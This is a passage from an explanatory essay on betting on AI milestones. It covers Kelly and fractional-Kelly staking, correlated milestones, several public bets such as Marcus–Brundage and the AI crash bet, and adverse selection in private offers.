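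The last dollars of a Kelly stake add very little because the slope of *G* is zero at the best stake. The forecaster can therefore keep a partial reserve and lose almost nothing if the cuts are small, though the loss grows as they get larger. The first cuts should come from long bets such as C, because money staked on C is unavailable for new offers for three years, while money staked on A is available again after one.

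D is an unusually good offer, though. A forecaster who gives a milestone 80% when traders give it 50% should first ask what the traders know. If offers like D keep appearing and half of those milestones fail, the forecaster has no edge and doesn't need a reserve.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these stakes depend on the forecaster's probabilities, and errors are costly. Suppose A's true chance is 55% instead of 60%. The forecaster still has an edge, but staking 20% gives almost exactly zero growth. If the true chance is 50%, growth is −0.020.

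Many bettors therefore stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Half the Kelly stake on A is 10% of the bankroll, which gives

0.60 ln(1.1) + 0.40 ln(0.9) = 0.0150,

or about 75% of the full growth. Jacot and Mochkovitch find that a third of the Kelly stake keeps about 55%. Staking too much is worse than staking too little by the same amount, since twice the Kelly stake on A gives slightly negative growth, while no stake at all gives zero.

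Smaller stakes also make bad runs easier to bear. Three losses in a row, which have a 6.4% chance for bets like A, would cut the bankroll by 49% at full stakes and 27% at half stakes.

Baker and McHale (2013) argue in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* that uncertainty about the probability is itself a reason to bet less. In their model, an event has a fixed true chance and the bettor's estimates scatter around it. Suppose the true chance is 60%, the price is $0.50, and the bettor is equally likely to estimate 50% or 70%. The estimates are right on average, but a full Kelly bettor stakes nothing in the first case and 40% of the bankroll in the second, for an average growth of −0.001. Halving the stakes, to nothing and 20%, raises the average growth to 0.010.

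They also give a rough correction, which *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states as a fraction of the Kelly stake:

*k* = (*p* − *q*)² / ((*p* − *q*)² + *σ*²).

Here *σ* is the typical error in the probability. For an edge of ten points, the formula gives half the Kelly stake if the error is ten points and 80% of it if the error is five. For C, whose edge is eight points, an error of ten points gives 39%. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reproduced Baker and McHale's calculation for an event with a 70% chance at even odds. The result was about half the Kelly stake for an error of 20 points and nearly all of it for an error of five. He notes that the proof assumes the bettor can take either side, which isn't always true. In Baker and McHale's simulations and their data on tennis bets, the reduced stakes did better than full Kelly stakes.

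A commenter under *Never Go Full Kelly* objected that a forecaster who has already averaged over their doubts has no further reason to bet less. Suppose a forecaster thinks A's chance is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, so their overall probability is 60%. The full Kelly stake for 60% gives a growth of about zero in the first case and 0.040 in the second. The average is 0.020, the same as if the forecaster were sure of 60%, because *G* is linear in *p* for a given stake.

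In Baker and McHale's model, the bettor stakes money on a raw estimate, whereas the commenter's forecaster has already corrected theirs. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) connects the two arguments for investment strategies, where half Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as full Kelly on the corrected one. In that model, half is the right fraction if the errors in the estimated edges are as large as the real differences between the edges.

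A forecaster who corrects their probability by moving it toward the market price, from *p* to *kp* + (1 − *k*)*q*, multiplies their edge, and therefore their stake, by *k*. Half Kelly on A is the same as full Kelly with a probability of 55%.

The forecaster in the running example reached 60% for A after taking the market into account. If their original estimate was 70%, the 20% stake is already half of the 40% they would have staked on that estimate. Halving it again would adjust for the market twice, which makes sense only if they doubt that they moved far enough or want smaller swings in their wealth. A forecaster who has never adjusted toward the market should do that first, and past forecasts can help show how far to move. Someone with few resolved forecasts won't know their typical error to within a factor of two, so the exact value of *k* matters less than avoiding full stakes on raw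 estimates.

Such errors can be expensive. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated bankroll and data from English football, and had them bet through the 2023–24 Premier League season. Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs ended with a profit. Grady and colleagues found that the models allowed poorly for errors in their own estimates. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% also made profit much harder, so staking can't explain all the losses. By contrast, Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, combined its probabilities with the public's and staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount.

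Being more accurate than the market isn't always enough. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Market price | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecast and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecast has the better Brier score. A Kelly bettor who trusts the forecast would still lose 28% of their bankroll on average. They would spend 64% of the bankroll on outcome 1, which costs $0.80 but has only a 10% chance, for an average loss of 56% of the bankroll. The 32% spent on outcome 2 breaks even on average because its price is fair. The 4% spent on outcome 3 brings an average profit of 28% of the bankroll, which offsets only half of the loss on outcome 1.

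Gu and colleagues propose other staking rules, each matched to a scoring rule. A forecaster who follows one of these rules and beats the market on the matching score has a positive expected profit, provided that trades barely move the price. For the Brier score, the rule is to buy contracts in proportion to the edge. That means buying equal numbers of contracts on A and B and a fifth fewer on C, whereas the Kelly stakes buy the most contracts on C. In tests on thousands of forecasts by AI models, only these rules reliably turned accuracy into profit. However, they guarantee only that the average profit is positive. They don't maximise it or determine how much of the bankroll to risk.

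### Other aims, and small bets

Not everyone wants to maximise log wealth, so the Kelly rule isn't optimal for all investors, even in the long run, as Tepelyan and Lam point out. Someone who needs the $10,000 for rent should bet less than the rule suggests. Someone who will give any winnings to a large charity might reasonably bet more, because the charity's need for money barely changes with the result. Economists often describe such preferences by a degree of risk aversion, which is 1 for someone who maximises log wealth. A person with a degree of 2 would stake about 10% on A, half the Kelly amount, even if they fully trusted their probability.

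Many bets on AI are also too small for the formula to seem necessary. People make them to put a disagreement on record, as Caplan and Yudkowsky did with $100. A $100 bet on A is 1% of the forecaster's bankroll. Its growth is 0.00195, compared with an expected profit of 0.002 per dollar of bankroll, so risk reduces its value by only 2.5%. For a bet of that size, the forecaster can ignore the formula and just check that the edge is positive.

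For large bets, the Kelly stake is still useful as an upper limit. Going above it adds risk and reduces long-run growth, so a person who cares about either should stay below it. How far below can depend on their preferences. Most people would need such a limit for amounts as large as MacAskill's $10,000 or Ho's potential loss of $200,000.

Small bets can also add up to a large one. Forty $100 bets that AI will arrive quickly would commit 40% of the forecaster's bankroll, and a general slowdown in AI could make most of them lose together.

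## Milestones that tend to arrive together

A bettor who treats linked milestones as unrelated will stake too much, and a forecaster who gets them all right has shown less skill than one who gets the same number of unrelated milestones right. How much this matters depends on how closely the milestones are linked, and why.

### Three kinds of dependence

One milestone can imply another. If a system scores 90% on a benchmark by the end of 2027, then some system has also scored at least 50% on it by then. The easier milestone is at least as likely, so its contract should cost at least as much. Suppose a contract on 50% costs $0.25 and one on 90% costs $0.30. A trader can buy yes on 50% for $0.25 and no on 90% for $0.70. The pair costs $0.95 and pays at least $1 whatever the score. The trader should check that both contracts specify the same harness and the same judge. If they don't, the harder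 milestone might resolve yes while the easier one resolves no.

Two milestones can also share a *common factor*, a cause that affects both, even if neither depends on the other. The general pace of AI progress is the obvious example, but a shortage of computing power or a new law could also delay many milestones at once.

Finally, one milestone can help cause another. *AI 2027* described a loop in which coding agents speed up AI research, the research produces better models, and those models make better coding agents. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that this loop is now visible, based partly on a claim in January by the head of Anthropic's coding product that AI was writing nearly all of the company's code. If the loop works as described, a coding milestone brings research milestones closer.

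The forecaster's probabilities alone can't show whether A helps cause B or both simply follow the pace of progress. In the running example, B has a 65% chance if A occurs and a 15% chance if A fails, and either link could produce those numbers. The two links have different implications when A fails for an unusual reason. Suppose the only company close to achieving A drops the project because of a lawsuit. If A was a step towards B, B becomes less likely. If both only follow the pace of progress, the lawsuit is no evidence about B, and the forecast should stay near 45% instead of falling to 15%.

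### A model with one common factor

A standard model gives each milestone *i* a score that is partly shared and partly its own:

*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* *F* + √(1 − *ρ*) *e*ᵢ.

*F* is the common factor, and *e*ᵢ stands for everything that affects only milestone *i*. *F* and all the *e*ᵢ are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of each score's variance that comes from the common factor. Milestone *i* occurs if its score passes a threshold, which the forecaster sets so that the milestone's overall probability is *p*ᵢ.

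For a known value of *F*, the milestones are independent, and each occurs with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢ) + √*ρ* *F*) / √(1 − *ρ*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal quantity is below *z*. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance overall and *ρ* is 0.5. Its chance is 64% if progress is at its expected pace (*F* = 0), 91% if the pace is one standard deviation faster, and 26% if it is one standard deviation slower.

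The table applies the model to milestones that each have a 60% chance.

| *ρ* | Chance that two both occur | Chance of the second if the first occurs | Chance of the second if the first fails | Chance that at least 8 of 10 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 36% | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 73% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 83% | 25% | 48% |
| 1 (always agree) | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

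A forecaster who finds *ρ* hard to imagine can instead estimate how likely the second milestone would be if the first had just occurred, then find the closest value in the third column and use the *ρ* in that row.

### How strongly AI results move together

AI benchmarks measure different skills, but models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that model *m* has one capability, *C*ₘ, and that benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b. The expected score is

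*σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year. On an illustrative benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 5, GPT-5 would score about 15%, and a model one year ahead of it would score about 73%. Scores on other benchmarks of similar difficulty would rise the same way in the same year, so milestones set at, say, 60% on each would tend to arrive together.

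The single number fits fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. It also predicted METR's time horizons, explaining 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

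But a bettor shouldn't use 0.73 as *ρ*. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark because newer models are better. Everyone already expects that improvement, and prices should reflect it. A bettor loses several bets at once only if a shared surprise makes many milestones arrive later than forecast. Scores on two benchmarks could both rise every year, and so be almost perfectly correlated over time, even if the forecaster's errors on them were unrelated.

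There is some evidence that one surprise can affect several milestones at once. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly improvement of the best models roughly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. A forecast that extended the existing trend in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone who bet against several benchmark milestones just before then could have lost many of those bets for that one reason. The evidence for a sudden change is inconclusive, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

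Evidence also points to uneven progress. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was too high for SWE-Bench Verified and too low for Cybench and OSWorld. By August 2026, Cotra found mathematics well ahead of her predictions, but logistics and video only roughly on track. Observer describes a similar split in business, where agents made large gains in research and coding while shopping agents and AI-driven browsers struggled to attract users.

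Companies also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns across the whole dataset and found that one general component accounted for about half the variance in scores. A second component, much weaker and on the edge of statistical significance, was higher for models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it.

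Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, many tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world.

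A bettor faces different risks in the two worlds. In a deep world, a research breakthrough could bring forward milestones that nobody was working on. In a contingent world, the common factor is largely money, so a fall in investment could delay every milestone. If a company lost interest in one task, that could delay only that task's milestone.

Nobody has measured *ρ* very precisely for forecasting errors on AI milestones. It is probably high for two coding benchmarks with the same deadline. It should be lower, though probably not zero, for a coding benchmark and the share of households that use a shopping agent.

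### The effect on stakes

Suppose the forecaster finds two contracts, each at $0.50 and each with a 60% chance, and stakes a share *f* of the bankroll on each. Let *a* be the probability that both milestones occur. The probability that neither occurs is then *a* − 0.2, and if exactly one occurs the bankroll doesn't change. Expected log growth is

*a* ln(1 + 2*f*) + (*a* − 0.2) ln(1 − 2*f*),

which is highest when *f* = 0.05 / (*a* − 0.1).

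| Relationship | Best stake on each | Growth at the best stake | Growth at 19.2% on each | Growth at 10% on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*a* = 36%) | 19.2% | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Both occur with probability 50% | 12.5% | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Always agree (*a* = 60%) | 10% | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

If the milestones always resolve the same way, the two contracts amount to one bet. The best total stake is 20%, the same as for a single contract, and splitting it between the two gains nothing. A forecaster who mistakenly treats them as independent would stake 38.5% in total, which cuts growth from about 0.020 to 0.001.

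The opposite mistake, staking 10% on each when they are independent, does less harm, reducing growth from 0.039 to 0.030. In the middle case, where both occur half the time, staking 10% on each hardly reduces growth at all. A forecaster who is unsure how strongly two milestones are linked should therefore lean towards the smaller stakes.

Dependence can also justify larger stakes if the bets are on opposite sides. Suppose a forecaster thinks a mathematics milestone is 60% likely and a robotics milestone is 40% likely, and buys yes on mathematics and no on robotics at $0.50 each. If the milestones were independent, the best stake would again be 19.2% on each. If they share a common factor that raises the probability of both occurring from 24% to 30%, the best stake rises to 25% on each. A fast year helps the first bet and hurts the second, and a slow year does the reverse, so the two bets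 seldom lose together. This approach suits someone who has a view on which fields are ahead but is unsure about the overall pace.

### Bets on a bundle

Some bets depend on how many milestones on a list occur. If ten tasks each have a 60% chance of success, the expected number of successes is six in every row of the first table. But the chance of at least eight successes rises from 17% if the tasks are independent to 60% if they always succeed or fail together. Dependent tasks often nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, so their total is more likely to be far from six than it would be if they were independent.

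Dependence can also hurt the person who needs successes. If they needed only four of the ten, their chance would be about 95% with independent tasks and 60% with tasks that all succeed or fail together. Broadly, dependence helps the side that needs an unusually high or low number of successes.

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on a bundle of this kind. Marcus is a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

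- Follow the plot, characters and humour of a new film, and summarise it without inventing anything.
- Answer similar questions about a new novel.
- Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without hallucinations.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
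- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking with a non-expert.
- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
- Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

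If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a probability of at least 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, to break even. Each man has promised to donate his own amount even if he wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charities. This doesn't change Brundage's break-even probability as long as he prefers his own choice of charity to Marcus's. Readers can't infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, as the announcement warns, because he would accept such terms at any probability of a Brundage win below 91%.

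If all ten tasks were equally likely and independent, each would need about an 89% chance of success for Brundage to have a 91% chance of winning. With *ρ* at 0.5, each would need about 93%. When the individual chances are this high, dependence hurts him slightly, because his main risk is that a common cause makes several tasks fail.

The tasks are far from equally likely, though. Brundage can miss only two, so he needs at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Even if AI were certain to manage the other seven tasks, each of these three would need a chance of about 55% if they were independent, or 91% if they always succeeded or failed together.

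The milestones also share judges. A panel that is strict about what deserves a Pulitzer may be equally strict about what deserves an Oscar, and could reject both for the same reason. The panel has broad discretion, including over tasks that nobody has attempted. It can count a task as feasible if it would take, for example, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Different systems can perform different tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

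In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving Brundage a 17% chance of winning. The same page listed much higher forecasts for single tasks with a later deadline, including 99% for answering questions about a novel and 90% for converting proofs before 2030. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

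Those forecasts are old by AI standards. As of June 2026, Marcus and Brundage had posted no result. The deadline is more than a year away, and the judges may take months after that to decide.

### The bet that sceptics conceded early

An earlier bet on a bundle of milestones ended long before its deadline. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu said they thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur.

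They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and asked for odds of 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Because a distant payment gives people little incentive to bet, they also offered the alternative of two-year contracts repeated until the final date.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet and staked $1,500 against their $500.

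Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on the first bet, and only 25% on the second. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it was profitable at those odds. Some readers took the bets as a sign that he expected AGI soon. He disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy.

Others objected that the bet didn't test the post, because a person could give dangerous AI a 30% chance by the end of the decade and still decline an even bet on 2026. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should think them much more likely. He was relying on the first kind of dependence, in which AGI would imply the milestones. Some commenters denied that this held for the physical tasks, arguing that an AI might take over the world without being able to wash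 dishes.

Barnett became less confident within months, after the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose sharply. He downloaded the problems, looked through them for the first time, and found many of them routine. He now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even points. By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, less than a year after the offer, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

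Barnett later reviewed the seven milestones.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would easily be enough |
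| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated intuition |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes, unloads them and stacks them at near-human speed | He still thought they had been right |
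| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | He had wanted a human-level standard, but most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

He was shocked that he had reasoned poorly about almost every milestone. He hadn't looked closely at what the tests required, and for MATH he had relied on other people's descriptions and a few published examples. The previous record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, an old, small model, so it was a poor guide to what newer models could do.

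A forecaster who misjudges several milestones through the same habit will get those forecasts wrong together, even if the milestones have nothing else in common. The pace of AI progress doesn't account for this shared error, and adding more milestones doesn't protect against it. The forecaster can reduce the risk by reading the actual test questions or by asking someone else to estimate each milestone separately.

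Such errors were expensive because the other side needed only two successes out of seven to win, so the sceptics gained little from being right about the robot. If the milestones were independent, the sceptics would have had a 58% chance of winning if each milestone had a 20% chance, but only a 6% chance if the real figure was 50%. Dependence between the milestones would have helped them. If all seven had succeeded or failed together, the sceptics' chances would have been 80% and 50%.

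A commenter who was willing to bet on the milestones by 2030 wanted to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Such a clause removes one cause that could delay all the milestones together, but "deliberate slowdown" needs a definition too. Another commenter asked whether the clause would cover OpenAI's decision to spend months testing GPT-4 before its release, and the first wasn't sure.

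### What an early milestone says about later ones

If milestones share a common factor, an early success raises the forecast for the rest. With *ρ* at 0.5 and each milestone at 60%, one success raises the chance of the next to 73%, two raise it to 80%, and three to 84%. Each success adds less than the one before because the forecaster already thinks progress is fast, and the next milestone could still fail for its own reasons.

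The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which early events people would learn most from. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three highly skilled general forecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would change that probability a lot. A second event could depend on the first, so the answers formed a branching tree.

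The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't occur. These estimates determine the question's *value of information*, which is how far the forecaster expects their belief to move. If an event would greatly change that belief but almost certainly won't happen, the question has a low value, because the forecaster learns almost nothing when the event doesn't occur.

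In the running example, B's result improves the forecast for C much more than A's does. A forecaster who mainly cares about C and has time to follow only one of the two earlier milestones should follow B.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

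The most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible. A question about AI matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. A famous milestone can therefore be nearly useless as evidence, either because forecasters already expect it or because they don't think it has much bearing on the outcome they care about.

The sample was very small, and forecasters had to make quick judgements about unlikely events many decades away. They also reported only how they expected to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues want to check what people actually do once the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

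Barnett's revisions show how unevenly early milestones can affect forecasts. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved further, from about 2070 to 2047, but this still left more than two decades between the two medians. He thought regulation, war and other obstacles could delay the second milestone without affecting the first. A bettor who shared his view would treat success on one benchmark as strong evidence about the next, but would still be very unsure about a milestone such as AI doing most paid work.

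### Ten successes can be one piece of evidence

Suppose an optimist gave each of ten milestones a 60% chance, a sceptic gave each 30%, and all ten occurred. If both treated the milestones as independent, the result was 1,024 times (2¹⁰) as likely under the optimist's forecasts as under the sceptic's. If both expected either all ten to occur or none, it was only twice as likely, so the ten correct forecasts would be no stronger evidence for the optimist than one.

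*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) studies how a contest can find a good forecaster when events are correlated. If all the events always have the same outcome, adding more doesn't help. If 100 events fall into ten independent blocks of ten, and the events within each block always have the same outcome, they provide as much information as ten independent events.

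One of their examples resembles the argument about the pace of AI. Every event has the same chance of occurring, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Once that chance is fixed, the events are independent. The best forecast in advance is 50% for every event, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. But if the chance turns out to be 75%, someone who entered 75% for every event expects a score of 0.19 and will almost certainly beat someone who entered 50% in a long contest. The same is true of someone who entered 25% if the chance turns out to be 25%. Adding more events to the contest doesn't stop a bold forecaster on the lucky side from winning.

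Frongillo and colleagues measure dependence between events with two numbers, *b* and *c*. Each event may depend strongly on a block of at most *b* events, and everything outside the block may change its probability by at most *c*. Their proposed contest picks a winner at random, with much better chances for people with better scores, because always choosing the person with the best score would tempt people to exaggerate.

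They prove that if *c* is small enough and there are enough events, this contest very probably picks a forecaster close to the best. The number of events that guarantees this grows with *b*², so raising *b* from 1 to 10 multiplies it by 100. This increase is cautious because it covers many possible patterns of dependence. For separate blocks of events that agree perfectly, ten times as many events would be enough.

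AI milestones may not meet the condition on *c*, because the general pace of progress can affect all of them. Ten more benchmarks with the same deadline would then add little evidence about who forecasts well. Forecasts from years with different rates of progress would provide more, and so would questions about which of two milestones will come first, since a fast year doesn't automatically favour either answer.

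## Deciding without a visible market price

Every stake calculated so far depends on a price. For many AI milestones, the forecaster has no price or an unreliable one. Four situations are common, and each rules out a different calculation.

- *No market exists.* The forecaster can't calculate an edge or a Kelly stake. They also lack the evidence a price would give them about whether their own probability is reasonable.
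- *A quote exists, but few contracts are for sale at it.* The forecaster knows the edge on the first few contracts but not on the whole stake, because each purchase may raise the price of the next.
- *The price is known today but not at the later decision date.* The forecaster can calculate the profit from buying now, but not the value of waiting. For B, that value ran from a gain of $0.16 to a loss of $0.10, depending on how the price responded to A's result.
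- *The price is whatever another person will accept.* The forecaster can calculate an edge for any terms they propose, but they don't know whether anyone will agree, or what agreement would tell them about the milestone.

### Reservation prices and the AI crash bet

A forecaster who can't see a market price can still work out a *reservation price*, the worst price at which they would accept the bet. For someone buying yes contracts, it is the highest price they would pay.

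If the forecaster cares only about average profit, their reservation price for B equals their probability, $0.45. That price is lower if the money will be tied up, and it falls as the stake grows. On the Kelly measure, a fixed $1,000 private bet on B from the $10,000 bankroll beats not betting only at prices below about $0.42. For a $2,000 stake, the limit is about $0.39.

Two people can agree on a bet whenever the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) announced such a bet in May 2025. Remmelt, who wants to restrict AI companies, would get $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026. Abramovitch, who described himself as an experienced trader and forecaster, would get $5,000 if it didn't. The price of a crash was therefore 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%.

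Remmelt estimated a roughly 25% chance of winning the bet, while Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. By their own estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800. With $30,000 at stake in total, any price between 4% and 25% would have given the same combined expected gain of $6,300 and changed only how they split it.

They negotiated over the criteria as well as the price. A crash would require at least two of three events:

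- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt wanted to measure investment because he thought investors might pull out while customers kept paying for subscriptions. Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates or tariffs could affect. A commenter pointed out that the criteria they settled on required a large fall in revenue, which wasn't what Remmelt mainly expected. Remmelt replied that he had asked for high odds and had to give something up in return.

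Eleven days after the announcement, Remmelt lowered his estimate to one in eight. At that probability he expected to lose $1,250, but he kept to the agreement. He could have tried to sell his position if the bet had been on an exchange.

By early 2026 Remmelt could no longer win. Bousfield, a forum commenter using figures up to February, noted that OpenAI had reportedly earned $13.1 billion in 2025 and at least another $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Even on low estimates, Anthropic had earned $1 billion in 2025 and $1.5 billion so far in 2026. Both companies had passed both years' thresholds, and Nvidia could account for only one of the two events Remmelt needed. Abramovitch agreed and asked Remmelt for payment months before the deadline. Unlike most bets against an event, this one could be decided early, because a company's revenue for the year can't fall back below a threshold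 it has already passed.

The outcome might have been less clear under other criteria. That same February, Pringle (2026) reported in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* that AI-related companies had lost about a trillion dollars in market value, which the revenue criteria did not capture.

### What agreed odds reveal

The $5,000 and $25,000 stakes show only that Remmelt would pay at least 16.7% for a crash and that Abramovitch would sell at 16.7% or less. Remmelt's own probability could have been 20% or 90%.

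An opening offer reveals even less, because the person making it may hope for a bargain. Remmelt had earlier offered to bet $3,125 against $25,000. He called this a probability of 12.5%, though the stakes imply 11.1%. Elsewhere he had guessed, without precise criteria in mind, that the chance of a crash that year was 40%. When someone asked why he was offering such poor odds, he said he wanted to profit.

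A reservation price can also differ from a belief because money is more useful in some outcomes than in others. Remmelt called the bet a hedge and planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities against weakened AI companies. If a dollar would be twice as useful to him after a crash, he could reasonably pay 16.7% for any probability above 1 in 11 (about 9%). On that assumption, his revised estimate of 1 in 8 would still have justified the bet.

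Beuoy works out the price that two people would agree on if both followed the Kelly rule and had no other bets. It is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their bankrolls. If one person believes 80%, the other believes 50%, and each has $50, they agree on 65% and the first stakes $21.43. With the original estimates for the crash, equal bankrolls would give a price of 14.5%. The actual price of 16.7% would require Remmelt to have about one and a half times Abramovitch's bankroll. But Remmelt said he didn't have a high income, and Abramovitch had offered to bet more, so bargaining over the criteria is a more likely explanation for the price.

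Refusals can narrow the range, but few people publish the offers they turned down. If Abramovitch had accepted 16.7% and refused 10%, his reservation price would have been somewhere between the two.

### When someone accepts the offer

Suppose the forecaster can't find a market for B and offers privately to buy yes contracts at $0.40. At a probability of 45%, each contract has an expected profit of $0.05. But people may be more willing to accept if they have reason to think B will fail. Suppose they accept 80% of the time when B will fail and 40% of the time when it will occur. The chance that an offer is accepted is

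0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.44 + 0.18 = 0.62,

and the chance that B occurs, given acceptance, is 0.18 / 0.62, or 29%. The forecaster has paid $0.40 for a contract worth $0.29, an average loss of $0.11. When people refuse, B's probability rises to 71%, but then the forecaster has no bet.

This can happen even if 45% is an excellent estimate. The forecaster's mistake is to judge the bet by the probability from before it was offered, even though the bet exists only if somebody accepts the offer.

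Acceptance multiplies the odds of B by the acceptance rate when B will occur divided by the rate when it will fail, here 40/80. At a price of $0.40, the forecaster breaks even when that ratio is about 0.81. If people accept 80% of the time when B will fail, they must accept at least 65% of the time when it will occur for the forecaster to avoid an expected loss. Lowering the offer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the people who still accept at $0.30 may be those with the best evidence against B.

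The ratio depends on why people accept. Someone who has publicly doubted AI progress for years would probably take the bet whatever they had heard that week, so the forecaster learns almost nothing from their acceptance. The same is true of someone who bets $100 to put a disagreement on record. The forecaster learns much more if the person who accepts works at the company trying to reach the milestone, has read the benchmark's rules more closely, or has noticed a gap in the wording. An offer open to everyone is riskier than one made to a named person, because the people who know most can choose to accept it.

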